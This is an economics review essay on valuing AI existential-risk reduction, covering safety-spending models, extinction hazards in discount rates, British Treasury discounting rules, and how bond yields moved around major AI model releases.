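At $7.5 million a life and a ρ of 1 percent, a $100 billion program would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction in ten years by about one in 23,000. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending of this size "straightforward to justify". Under the baseline assumption about effectiveness, however, $100 billion lowers the risk by only about one in 90,000. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and Jones's simulations use a range in which spending a year's GDP removes between none and 99 percent of the removable risk.

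Lashkari thought it unclear what the investment in Jones's model would consist of. He also doubted that it could be separated from the choice of how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures also affect development. If much of safety policy means developing AI more slowly, its main drawback is delayed benefits, which Jones's budget does not include. Lashkari also put total American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP. Under the baseline, society would spend almost sixteen times as much on making AI safe as on building it, and it is hard to imagine researchers using that much money well.

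Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed with Jones that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but questioned whether the value of a statistical life reflects what societies will pay to prevent extinction. Chevalier tested this against spending on asteroid defense, where the method of prevention is much better defined than for AI. NASA showed in 2022 that it could deflect an asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft. Chevalier estimated that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the ten-year risk to the average American by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use.

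Low spending on asteroids could mean that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths would suggest, or that voters struggle to judge very small risks. Countries may also hope to benefit from each other's spending. Chevalier considered all three explanations and thought the last two would be even more serious for AI. The low spending is therefore weak evidence that preventing extinction is worth little, but good evidence that governments will not spend the recommended amount just because an economist has calculated it with the formula.

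*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how safety spending reduces risk instead of assuming a curve that relates the two. An AI company divides its computing power between making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so early work protects against more of the risk. In the baseline, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, or about two months' worth. The probability of a permanent loss of human control falls from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the danger is greater to begin with.

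Gan's customers thus remove between a third and almost half of the risk by giving up two months of AI services, while Jones's society removes a quarter of it by spending a year's GDP. The two models differ enormously in how much a given sacrifice reduces the risk, which is the quantity that matters most. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they show that Jones's baseline could be far too pessimistic, but not that safety research is cheap.

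Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by calculating what a planner would pay for complete safety. Even if the probability of doom is only around 1 percent, their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. That amount is an upper limit on the budget for a program that eliminates the risk. A program that removes a tenth of the risk is worth roughly a tenth as much.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't consider its incentives to harm or help them. If some misaligned superintelligences would leave people alone, the extinction risk is lower, and so is the largest reduction in risk that any program could achieve.

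### When a lower interest rate means less spending

Barro (2013), in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, found that whether lower interest rates strengthen the case for prevention, as the argument for a low rate suggests, depends on why rates are low. People survive Barro's disasters, so they are recoverable in the sense used here, but spending reduces their probability, as in the extinction formula.

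Society spends a fraction τ of GDP each year on protecting the environment. The yearly probability of an environmental disaster is q = q(0) × e^(−λτ), so λ measures how well the spending works. A disaster permanently destroys a fraction d of GDP. Barro bases the size of d on 185 economic collapses in 40 countries since 1870, which reduced GDP per person by 21 percent on average. At the best level of spending,

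r − g = (1 − τ) × λq × (E[(1 − d)^(1−γ)] − 1) / (γ − 1)

where r is the expected return on shares and g is expected growth. The left side is the yearly return that prevention has to match. The right side is the benefit of spending slightly more, which is larger when disasters are more likely or more severe, or when people are more averse to risk.

The table shows what happens when λ is 20 and Barro changes one assumption at a time:

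| Change from the baseline | Required return, r − g | Best spending, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| ρ falls from 4.4% to 3% | Falls | 6.3 |
| γ rises from 3.3 to 5 | Rises | 7.2 |
| Disasters are 10% larger | Rises | 5.4 |

If people are more patient, the required return falls and society should spend more on prevention, as the usual argument suggests. But higher risk aversion and larger disasters both raise the required return and still justify more spending, because they raise the benefit of prevention by more than enough to offset the higher return. So a required return that is low because people don't mind risk, or because disasters are mild, goes with less spending. A planner therefore cannot tell whether a low market rate is a reason to spend more on prevention without knowing what caused it.

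Barro had no better evidence than Jones on how well spending reduces risk. A λ of 10 means that spending the first 1 percent of GDP lowers the yearly probability of disaster from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent, and Barro could not judge whether this was "roughly correct or way too big or way too small". When λ is below 8.63, optimal spending is zero. At a λ of 20, halving the baseline probability of an environmental disaster cuts optimal spending from 4.2 to 0.7 percent of GDP, a bigger change than any in the table.

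### Several catastrophes at once

A society that spent several percent of GDP on AI safety would have less left to spend on other dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why society cannot value each prevention program separately and add up the results. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them, and γ is 2. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and at the future date, to prevent either one. They would give up 60 percent to prevent both, rather than the combined 80 percent, because the first sacrifice makes them poorer and so a second one hurts more.

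Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each program passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since people would give up 40 percent to prevent one catastrophe. But after paying for one program, they would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than the 35 percent it would cost. The best policy is therefore to prevent one and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

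The threat of the second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable. If only one of them existed, people would give up 33 percent of consumption to prevent it. The other catastrophe raises this to 40 percent because it would leave them poorer, and a poorer person gains more from keeping a given amount of consumption. (A second extinction risk has the opposite effect, since people who escape the first may not live to enjoy it.)

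Many small programs can interact in the same way. If society faces a long list of catastrophes, would give up 2 percent of consumption to prevent any one of them, and can prevent each at a cost of 1.5 percent, it should prevent 17 when γ is 2 but only six when γ is 4. A billion-dollar program is too small by itself to affect the value of anything else. But if society spent 15.8 percent of its income on AI safety, and γ were 2, giving up another dollar of consumption for pandemic prevention or nuclear security would reduce wellbeing by 41 percent more than it does now.

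## Extinction risk as part of the discount rate

The possibility of human extinction is a reason to discount future benefits, separate from impatience and economic growth. A new reservoir, for example, does no good if everyone dies before it fills. The same reasoning applies to AI safety programs, but these programs may reduce the same extinction risk that is used to discount their benefits.

### Adding the hazard to pure time preference

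Let h be the extinction hazard, the yearly probability of extinction given survival so far. If h is 1 percent, people have a 99 percent chance of surviving one year and a 98 percent chance of surviving two. When the danger is spread evenly over time, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−ht). A benefit that would add b to wellbeing at date t adds nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it, so its expected value today is

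e^(−ht) × e^(−ρt) × b = e^(−(ρ+h)t) × b

The exponents add, so the hazard acts exactly like extra pure time preference. For consumption benefits, the discount rate also includes a growth term, making it ρ + h + γg, where g is the growth rate.

The stochastic Euler equation gives the same answer because M is zero after extinction. In the three-state example, a 2 percent chance of extinction over ten years is a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, which accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the 5.7 percent risk-free rate.

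Although ρ and h have the same effect in the formula, they have different justifications. Pure time preference (ρ) expresses how much people care about the future, while the hazard (h) is a forecast of extinction risk. A planner who thinks that wellbeing in 2100 matters as much as wellbeing today should still discount it for the chance that nobody will be alive then.

An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year lowers the present value of a benefit by 1 percent if it arrives in ten years and by 10 percent if it arrives in a century. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the reductions are 10 and 63 percent.

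Assuming a constant hazard can exaggerate how much the distant future should be discounted. If the hazard is 1 percent a year for thirty years and 0.1 percent afterwards, the chance of surviving a century is 69 percent, compared with 37 percent if it stays at 1 percent. Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. If it is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 57 percent, as if the hazard were 0.57 percent a year instead of the average of 1 percent. This is because most of the worlds in which people survive that long are ones where the hazard is zero.

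### Stern's figure and the British rate

The best-known estimate of the hazard comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Stern rejected pure time preference for decisions that transfer wealth irreversibly from future generations to the present one, but allowed for a chance that those generations will never exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) uses Stern's figure of about 0.1 percent a year as its estimate of today's hazard. That is close to Jones's baseline for AI alone, a 1 percent risk over about ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.14 percent a year, though not every such catastrophe would cause extinction.

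Natural dangers account for almost none of the extinction risk in Stern's discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that the natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. Stern's figure is at least 870 times as high, so nearly all of it has to come from things people do and could in principle stop doing.

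The British government has used a much larger allowance for catastrophe. The 3.5 percent rate that it applied until autumn 2026 included 1.5 percentage points for time preference. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) splits these into 0.5 points for pure time preference and 1 point for "catastrophic risk", written L. The guidance defines L loosely, as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects usually rise with income. If L were purely an extinction hazard, it would imply a 26 percent chance of extinction within thirty years.

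Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, found that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping the 1 percent but treating all of it as a risk premium for the average project. Their risk-free rate is 2 percent. The formula behind it gives 1.875 percent:

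0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5%

The first two terms are the usual ones for pure time preference and growth. The last corrects for rare disasters such as deep recessions, which lower the rate because people survive them. An extinction hazard would raise the rate, but the formula has no term for the probability of extinction.

On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated the discounting rules in *The Green Book* (2013), the British manual for appraising public spending. The headline rate is now 3 percent, the sum of the two components that Freeman and Groom proposed. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

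Freeman and Groom also proposed a rate of 1.5 percent for "social insurance" projects, which pay off most when society is in severe trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defenses against the largest terrorist attacks. A program against a recoverable AI catastrophe could plausibly qualify. The billion-dollar program from the opening example is worth $1.11 billion at 3 percent and $1.29 billion at 1.5 percent.

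### Counting the same danger twice

An extinction hazard belongs in the discount rate for a reservoir because building a reservoir does nothing about extinction. An AI safety program is different. Suppose it permanently lowers the hazard from h to h − Δ. The probability that people are alive at date t rises from e^(−ht) to e^(−(h−Δ)t), and the increase can be written as

(1 − e^(−Δt)) × e^(−(h−Δ)t)

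The first factor is the probability that the danger the program removes would have killed everyone by date t. The second is the probability of surviving every other danger until then. With pure time preference included, the planner should therefore discount the first factor at ρ + h − Δ. This rate excludes the removed hazard, which is already counted in the size of the benefit, but covers all remaining hazards, including any AI risk the program fails to remove.

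Suppose ρ is 1 percent, AI creates a hazard of 1 percent a year, and other causes add 0.1 percent. Each year that civilization survives produces one unit of wellbeing. A program that eliminates the AI hazard raises expected discounted wellbeing from 1/0.021, or 47.6, to 1/0.011, or 90.9, so its true value is 43.3. The table shows the values a planner would get by discounting the first factor at different rates.

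| What the discount rate contains | Rate | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference only | 1.0% | 50.0 |
| Pure time preference and the other hazards | 1.1% | 43.3 |
| Pure time preference and all hazards, including AI | 2.1% | 15.4 |

Leaving the AI hazard in the discount rate cuts the program's estimated value by almost two-thirds. Removing every hazard overstates the value by about 15 percent, because some of the people the program saves would later die of something else.

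The same rule applies to a one-time risk. In the valuation formula, V_T already accounts for dangers after date T, but something else might end civilization before then. The discount rate should therefore be ρ plus the hazard from other causes. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year, saving a life in thirty years is worth $7.2 million today instead of $7.4 million.

The old British rules made this error hard to avoid. They discounted effects on health and life at 1.5 percent, leaving out the growth component for much the same reason that it cancels in the valuation formula. Freeman and Groom would prefer to value health in money at each date and apply the ordinary rate, which can give the same result. Two-thirds of the 1.5 percent was L, so an official appraising a program against extinction would have needed to subtract the part of L that represented the danger the program removed, but the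 Treasury had never said which risks made up L. At 1.5 percent, a life saved in thirty years counts for 64 percent of a life saved today. If L had consisted entirely of the danger the program removed, the right figure would have been 86 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the problem by representing the hazard that policy can change as a probability of survival, separate from ρ, which may still include natural dangers that nobody can reduce.

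### The paradox of doom

A UK government policy paper concludes that when the discount rate includes catastrophe risk, a high L means society should consume more in the near term. If people save less because they fear catastrophe, market interest rates rise too. Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Paradox of Doom* and argue that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

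They start from a model in which people face constant yearly risks of individual death, m, and extinction, h, and there is no other reason to discount. They work out the discount factor, the weight that next year's wellbeing gets relative to this year's, for several points of view. In the table, b is the birth rate. The last two columns give the resulting discount rates when m is 1 percent and births exactly replace deaths.

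| Whose wellbeing counts | Discount factor | Rate if h is 0.2% | Rate if h is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| A dynasty | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.2% | 1.2% |

To a selfish individual, dying alone is as bad as dying with everyone else, so both risks count fully toward the discount rate. Individual death matters less to someone who cares about their whole dynasty, because their descendants will still be there to consume. If births replace deaths, only extinction risk remains in the rate. Someone who cares about passing on their genes falls in between, because a child carries only about half of a parent's genome. The exponent α, which is 0.5 in the table, measures how much of the lineage a birth replaces.

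Reproduction protects a family against individual deaths but not against extinction, so a rise in h raises the discount rate by about one percentage point in every row. The rate rises sixfold for a dynasty or a society but less than doubles for the selfish individual.

A dynasty that cares about total wellbeing subtracts population growth from its discount rate, because more people will be alive to benefit. One that cares only about average wellbeing discounts at h whether its population grows or shrinks. Extinction causes discounting only when its timing is uncertain. Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where everybody knows the extinction date in advance, and the discount rate before that date then reflects individual mortality alone, however near the date is.

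These results are sound, but the paradox doesn't follow from them as generally as Growiec and Prettner suggest. Their model doesn't include spending on prevention. They reason that people who think extinction is more likely become more impatient, that impatient people invest less in the future, and that preventing extinction is an investment in the future. This reasoning works for investments like reservoirs, but for prevention it leaves out half of the effect, because a greater hazard also means there is more to prevent. They allow an exception for cases where people believe that a particular intervention would lower the risk. But nobody would fund an intervention without believing it had some chance of working, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter.

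A simple calculation separates the two effects. If each year of civilization produces wellbeing u, expected discounted wellbeing is u/(ρ + h). The table sets u to 1 and ρ to 1 percent.

| Hazard, h | Wellbeing | Gain from cutting h by 0.1 point | Gain from halving h | Gain from halving h, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 9% |
| 1% | 50.0 | 2.6 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 5% | 16.7 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 71% |
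| 10% | 9.1 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 83% |

Growiec and Prettner are right if a given effort removes a fixed amount of risk. Cutting the hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth about three times as much when it starts at 0.2 percent as when it starts at 1 percent, because the people saved in the more dangerous world are likely to die sooner from the remaining risk.

If the effort removes a fixed share of the risk, the result reverses over the range most people would consider plausible. Halving the hazard adds 16.7 units when the hazard is 1 percent but only 7.6 when it is 0.2 percent. The gain peaks at a hazard of about 1.4 percent and then declines, falling back to 7.6 at 10 percent, so the paradox reappears only when the danger is extreme.

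The gain in units is the right measure if society makes a single payment today. If society has to pay for the program every year, the payments also end with extinction, and the percentage gain matters more. To halve a hazard of 0.2 percent, people should be willing to give up at most 8 percent of each year's wellbeing. The limit is 25 percent for a hazard of 1 percent and 45 percent for a hazard of 10 percent. When payments are yearly and the program removes a fixed share of the hazard, a greater hazard always strengthens the incentive to fund it.

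Which assumption is right depends on the program. Barro's formula makes the fixed-share assumption, since each extra percent of GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Better methods for training and monitoring AI systems might also remove a fixed share, since they would prevent more disasters if more were coming. Asteroid defense removes a fixed amount, because the number of asteroids doesn't depend on AI. If the AI hazard rises from 0.1 to 1 percent and other hazards are negligible, the value of removing a small asteroid risk falls by 70 percent, while the value of removing a small fraction of the AI hazard triples. A greater threat from AI is therefore a reason to spend less on unrelated dangers and, in most cases, more on reducing AI risk.

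The paradox also requires a risk that continues year after year. With a one-time risk, such as the one Jones models, lowering the probability of extinction from 20 to 19 percent is worth as much as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent, because the people who survive face the same future in both cases.

When a danger is ongoing, the incentive to reduce it today depends on how safe the world will be later. Eliminating a 1 percent risk this year is worth 1 percent of the value of the future. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year forever, the future is worth 50 units. If it drops to 0.1 percent after thirty years, the future is worth 72. For a more patient planner, with a ρ of 0.1 percent, the figures are 91 and 385. Someone who expects permanent danger therefore has less reason to reduce today's risk than someone who thinks humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", a phrase that Trammell and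 Aschenbrenner trace to Carl Sagan.

### Why a richer society might choose a lower hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether there is reason to expect the hazard to fall. In their main model, technology grows at a constant rate and makes the world richer and more dangerous. Each year, a planner decides what share of potential consumption people keep and what share they give up for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share people keep, consumption is Ax and the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β. Because β is larger than α, society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and devoting all new capacity to safety.

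At first the planner spends nothing on safety. People are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the hazard rises along with technology. Eventually the planner starts to give up some consumption, and from then on the best policy satisfies

c^(1−γ) = β × h × v

where v is the value of civilization's future. The left side is the benefit of consuming proportionally more today. The right side is the cost, since consuming 1 percent more raises the hazard by β percent, and the hazard threatens everything that v stands for.

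If γ is 2, the left side is 1/c, which halves each time consumption doubles. The value of the future cannot keep growing to make up for this, because the value of a year of life has an upper limit when γ is above 1, so the hazard has to fall. Richer people gain little from more consumption but have just as much to lose by dying, so they buy more safety.

The long-run outcome depends on γ:

| Risk aversion, γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
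|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially toward zero | Positive |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant above zero | Zero |

When γ is exactly 1, the hazard approaches zero too slowly, and the accumulated risk keeps growing without limit.

Pure time preference (ρ) doesn't appear in the table. With a γ above 1, even a very impatient planner eventually drives the hazard toward zero, but impatience delays safety spending and makes the hazard higher in the meantime. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, γ is 1.5, ρ and technological growth are both 2 percent, and today's hazard is Stern's 0.1 percent. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, in the long run by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Halving ρ would make the long-run hazard about 43 percent lower at any given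 level of technology.

A falling hazard also changes how a planner should discount the distant future. In the example, the chance of survival never drops below 65 percent, so the hazard's contribution to the average yearly discount rate shrinks toward zero as the horizon lengthens. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival would drop to 65 percent after about 430 years and to less than 1 percent after 5,000.

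The result depends on γ being above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, but studies of how the value of life rises with income point to a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. If γ is 0.5 and nothing else in the example changes, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, and civilization can then expect to last about another 200 years. Time preference matters a great deal in this case, because lowering ρ from 2 to 1 percent reduces the permanent hazard from 0.5 to 0.17 percent a year.

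The model also implies, controversially, that faster growth can make survival more likely. A richer society chooses more safety, so faster growth brings forward the date when the hazard declines and shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. This result applies to dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from developing the technology, as in Jones's models of AI, the effect of speed is ambiguous, and stopping development altogether is the safest course.

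Everything after the turning point assumes that governments follow the best policy, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may fall far short of it. If nobody ever gave up any consumption for safety, the hazard in their example would keep rising by 2 percent a year, and the chance of surviving the next 200 years would be about 7 percent.

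## Whether the risk-free rate is low when AI may transform the economy

The last premise in the argument for a low discount rate is that the risk-free rate is low. Weitzman's figure of 1 percent is for an economy that grew by about 2 percent a year. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe often also think it could make everyone much richer, and expected growth is usually the largest part of the risk-free rate.

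### The extended Ramsey formula

Economists often summarize what determines the risk-free rate in an extended version of the Ramsey formula, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey's work on saving in the 1920s:

risk-free rate = ρ + h + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

The first three terms are the familiar ones for pure time preference, the extinction hazard and expected consumption growth. The last term corrects for uncertainty. Here σ is the volatility of consumption growth (the standard deviation of its yearly rate).

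Uncertainty lowers the rate because marginal utility rises more in bad outcomes than it falls in good ones. With a γ of 2, cutting consumption by half raises marginal utility from 1 to 4, while increasing it by half lowers marginal utility only to 0.44. If the two outcomes are equally likely, average marginal utility is 2.2, although average consumption hasn't changed. People who face this uncertainty therefore save more, which pushes interest rates down.

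The formula is the stochastic Euler equation applied to a safe asset, assuming that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve whose center and width everybody knows. Weitzman's calibration sets γ at 2.5, growth at 2 percent, volatility at 4 percent and ρ at 0.5 percent, and leaves out extinction:

| Term | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% |
| Extinction hazard, h | 0.0% |
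| Growth, γg | 5.0% |
| Uncertainty, ½γ(γ + 1)σ² | −0.7% |
| Risk-free rate | 4.8% |

The historical rate is about 1 percent.

### The risk-free rate puzzle

Economists call this gap the risk-free rate puzzle. According to the formula, people who expect 2 percent growth should want to borrow against their higher future income until interest rates reach almost 5 percent, but for most of the past century they lent to the US government at much lower rates. The next table shows how much each input alone would have to change for the formula to give a rate of 1 percent.

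| Input | Weitzman's value | Value that gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% | −3.3% |
| Growth, g | 2% | 0.5% |
| Volatility, σ | 4% | 10% |
| Risk aversion, γ | 2.5 | 0.26 or 24 |

None of these values is easy to accept. A negative ρ would mean that people care more about wellbeing next year than this year. A γ of 24 fits the interest rate because the uncertainty term grows with the square of γ, but then one more percentage point of expected growth would raise interest rates by 24 points. A γ of 0.26 also fits the interest rate, but it makes the high return on shares even harder to explain, since people so tolerant of risk would demand almost no premium for holding them. A γ of 50, which seems necessary to explain Cochrane's data on shares, gives a risk-free rate of 88 percent if growth is 2 percent and volatility is 1 percent.

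Some economists respond by splitting γ into two numbers, one for how much people dislike risk and one for how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Only the second determines how strongly growth raises interest rates, so people can demand a large premium for holding shares and still accept a low return on safe bonds.

Fat tails could also explain the gap of 3.8 points. If the price of a guaranteed future payment can grow without limit, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the risk-free rate can fall without limit. But fat tails could as easily produce a rate of −20 percent, so they make a low rate compatible with the Euler equation but don't determine how low it should be.

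Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) made the tail measurable by using the world wars and the Great Depression to estimate how often economies collapse and by how much. If a disaster that destroys a fraction d of consumption has a yearly probability q, it lowers the risk-free rate by about

q × ((1 − d)^(−γ) − 1)

With Weitzman's γ of 2.5, a 0.8 percent chance each year that consumption will halve lowers the risk-free rate by 3.7 percentage points, to 1.1 percent, but lowers average annual growth by only 0.4 points.

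The risk of an AI catastrophe could raise or lower the risk-free rate. A yearly chance of 0.1 percent that AI will halve consumption lowers the rate by almost 0.5 percentage points, while the same chance of extinction raises it by 0.1 points. If every AI catastrophe either halves consumption or causes extinction, AI risk raises the rate only if more than about 82 percent of catastrophes are extinctions. Redwood Research's guess that an AI takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction is far below that threshold.

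### How high an AI boom could push the rate

If everyone expected growth of 10 percent a year and nothing else in Weitzman's calibration changed, the growth term would be 25 percent and the risk-free rate 24.8 percent. The $1.5 billion benefit from the opening example, ten years away, would be worth $126 million today. With a γ of 1, the rate would be about 10 percent and the benefit would be worth roughly $530 million. In both cases, the benefit would be worth less than the program's $1 billion cost.

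But nobody knows that such a boom is coming. Suppose growth over the whole period will be either 10 percent or 2 percent a year:

| Probability of the boom | 10-year risk-free rate | 30-year risk-free rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

A 10 percent chance of the boom raises the 30-year rate by less than half a percentage point. A dollar delivered after thirty years of 10 percent growth is worth almost nothing today, so that chance lowers a safe 30-year bond's value by about 10 percent. Even faster growth would barely raise the rate further, because the bond's payoff in a boom is already worth almost nothing.

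The same limit applies to extinction, since M is zero when nobody survives. A probability P that M will be zero or nearly zero by year t adds at most −ln(1 − P)/t to the risk-free rate. If P is 10 percent, that is at most 1.1 percentage points on the ten-year rate and 0.4 points on the 30-year rate. Adding five points to the 30-year rate would require P to be at least 78 percent. Long-term interest rates can therefore look ordinary even when there is a moderate probability of transformative AI.

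### The case that transformative AI raises interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real (after-inflation) interest rates, whether they expected a boom or extinction. People who expect to be rich want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to be dead have little reason to save. Both groups save less, so borrowers have to pay higher interest. With a ρ of 1 percent and a γ of 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

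This is hard to test because most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so a researcher has to guess what inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and for countries without them they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation. They corrected the resulting ten-year real rates for the risk that governments default, then compared them with forecasts of ten-year growth from a survey covering 89 countries.

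In the paper's estimates, real rates rose on average by about half a percentage point for each percentage point rise in expected growth. Higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, and the countries' histories overlap too much to count as independent evidence. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the paper's latest version, from June 2026, again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Some earlier research, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

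The size of the estimate matters as much as its sign, because the effect of growth on the rate in the extended Ramsey formula is γ. The regressions therefore suggest a γ of about 0.5, close to the range that Lashkari inferred from the value of life. With that γ and Weitzman's other inputs, the formula gives a risk-free rate of 1.5 percent for growth of 2 percent and 5.7 percent for growth of 10 percent. The risk-free rate puzzle nearly disappears, and an AI boom raises the rate by four points instead of twenty. However, errors in measuring expected growth would make the estimate too low, and Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact number.

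The evidence on extinction is less direct. No market has priced a large and well-understood risk of it, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individual mortality. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People who expect to die early can still care about relatives who will outlive them, but people who expect extinction can't, so the effect of extinction risk on saving might be even larger. However, people have to believe in a danger before they act on it, and a diagnosis is much easier to believe than a forecast about AI.

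The link between growth and interest rates can fail for several reasons, most of which Chow and colleagues discuss. Growth raises rates only if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, such as treatments for aging, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich they become. The same is true if people care only about consuming more than their neighbors, since a boom that lifts everybody leaves their relative positions unchanged. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise the rate. Greater uncertainty about future consumption makes people save more, which lowers the rate and counteracts the effects of both growth and extinction risk.

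The risk-free rate also depends on who benefits from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates instead rise substantially beforehand.

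### What bond markets did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi looked for these effects in the prices of US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about the future of AI on such dates, long-term yields should move.

Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks after a model's release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields also fell on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the US government's inflation-linked bonds, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

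With only 30 dates, the changes could well be due to chance, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years and counted how often these produced changes as extreme as the real ones. They also ran a stricter test that kept the spacing of the releases but shifted the bond data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the resulting p-values, corrected for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

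| Releases and window | Random dates | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, 15 trading days either side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30, 30 trading days either side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases, 15 days either side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" releases, 30 days either side | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The last two rows group the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI changed on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The date moved closer around 17 releases ("faster") and further away around the other 13 ("slower"). Yields fell clearly around the "faster" releases, but their changes around the "slower" ones were indistinguishable from chance. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation between the change in yield and the change in the forecast date was 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved forward the most.

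The result is reasonably solid for the shorter window but weak for the longer one. Removing any single release changes it little, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. It is also puzzling that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 responded consistently, even though Nvidia's profits depend heavily on AI.

### What falling yields could mean

In the extended Ramsey formula, a falling rate means slower expected growth, more uncertainty or a lower hazard. Andrews and Farboodi add that M would also be zero after a boom that left nobody lacking anything. A lower chance of either utopia or extinction would therefore reduce yields.

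They tested this with pairs of bonds. Suppose two bonds that pay on the same date are worth $60 and $80. If the probability that M will be zero by that date falls from 10 to 5 percent, both prices rise by 5.6 percent and their ratio stays at three to four. A change in the ratio must therefore come from the states in which M is above zero. Around the model releases, ordinary Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities, and the change was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Fading expectations of utopia or extinction therefore cannot explain everything, though they might explain part of the decline.

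If γ is 2 and there is a single representative agent, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the totals would be 1.47 and 2.93 points. The second number in each pair is about twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Changes in uncertainty contributed little.

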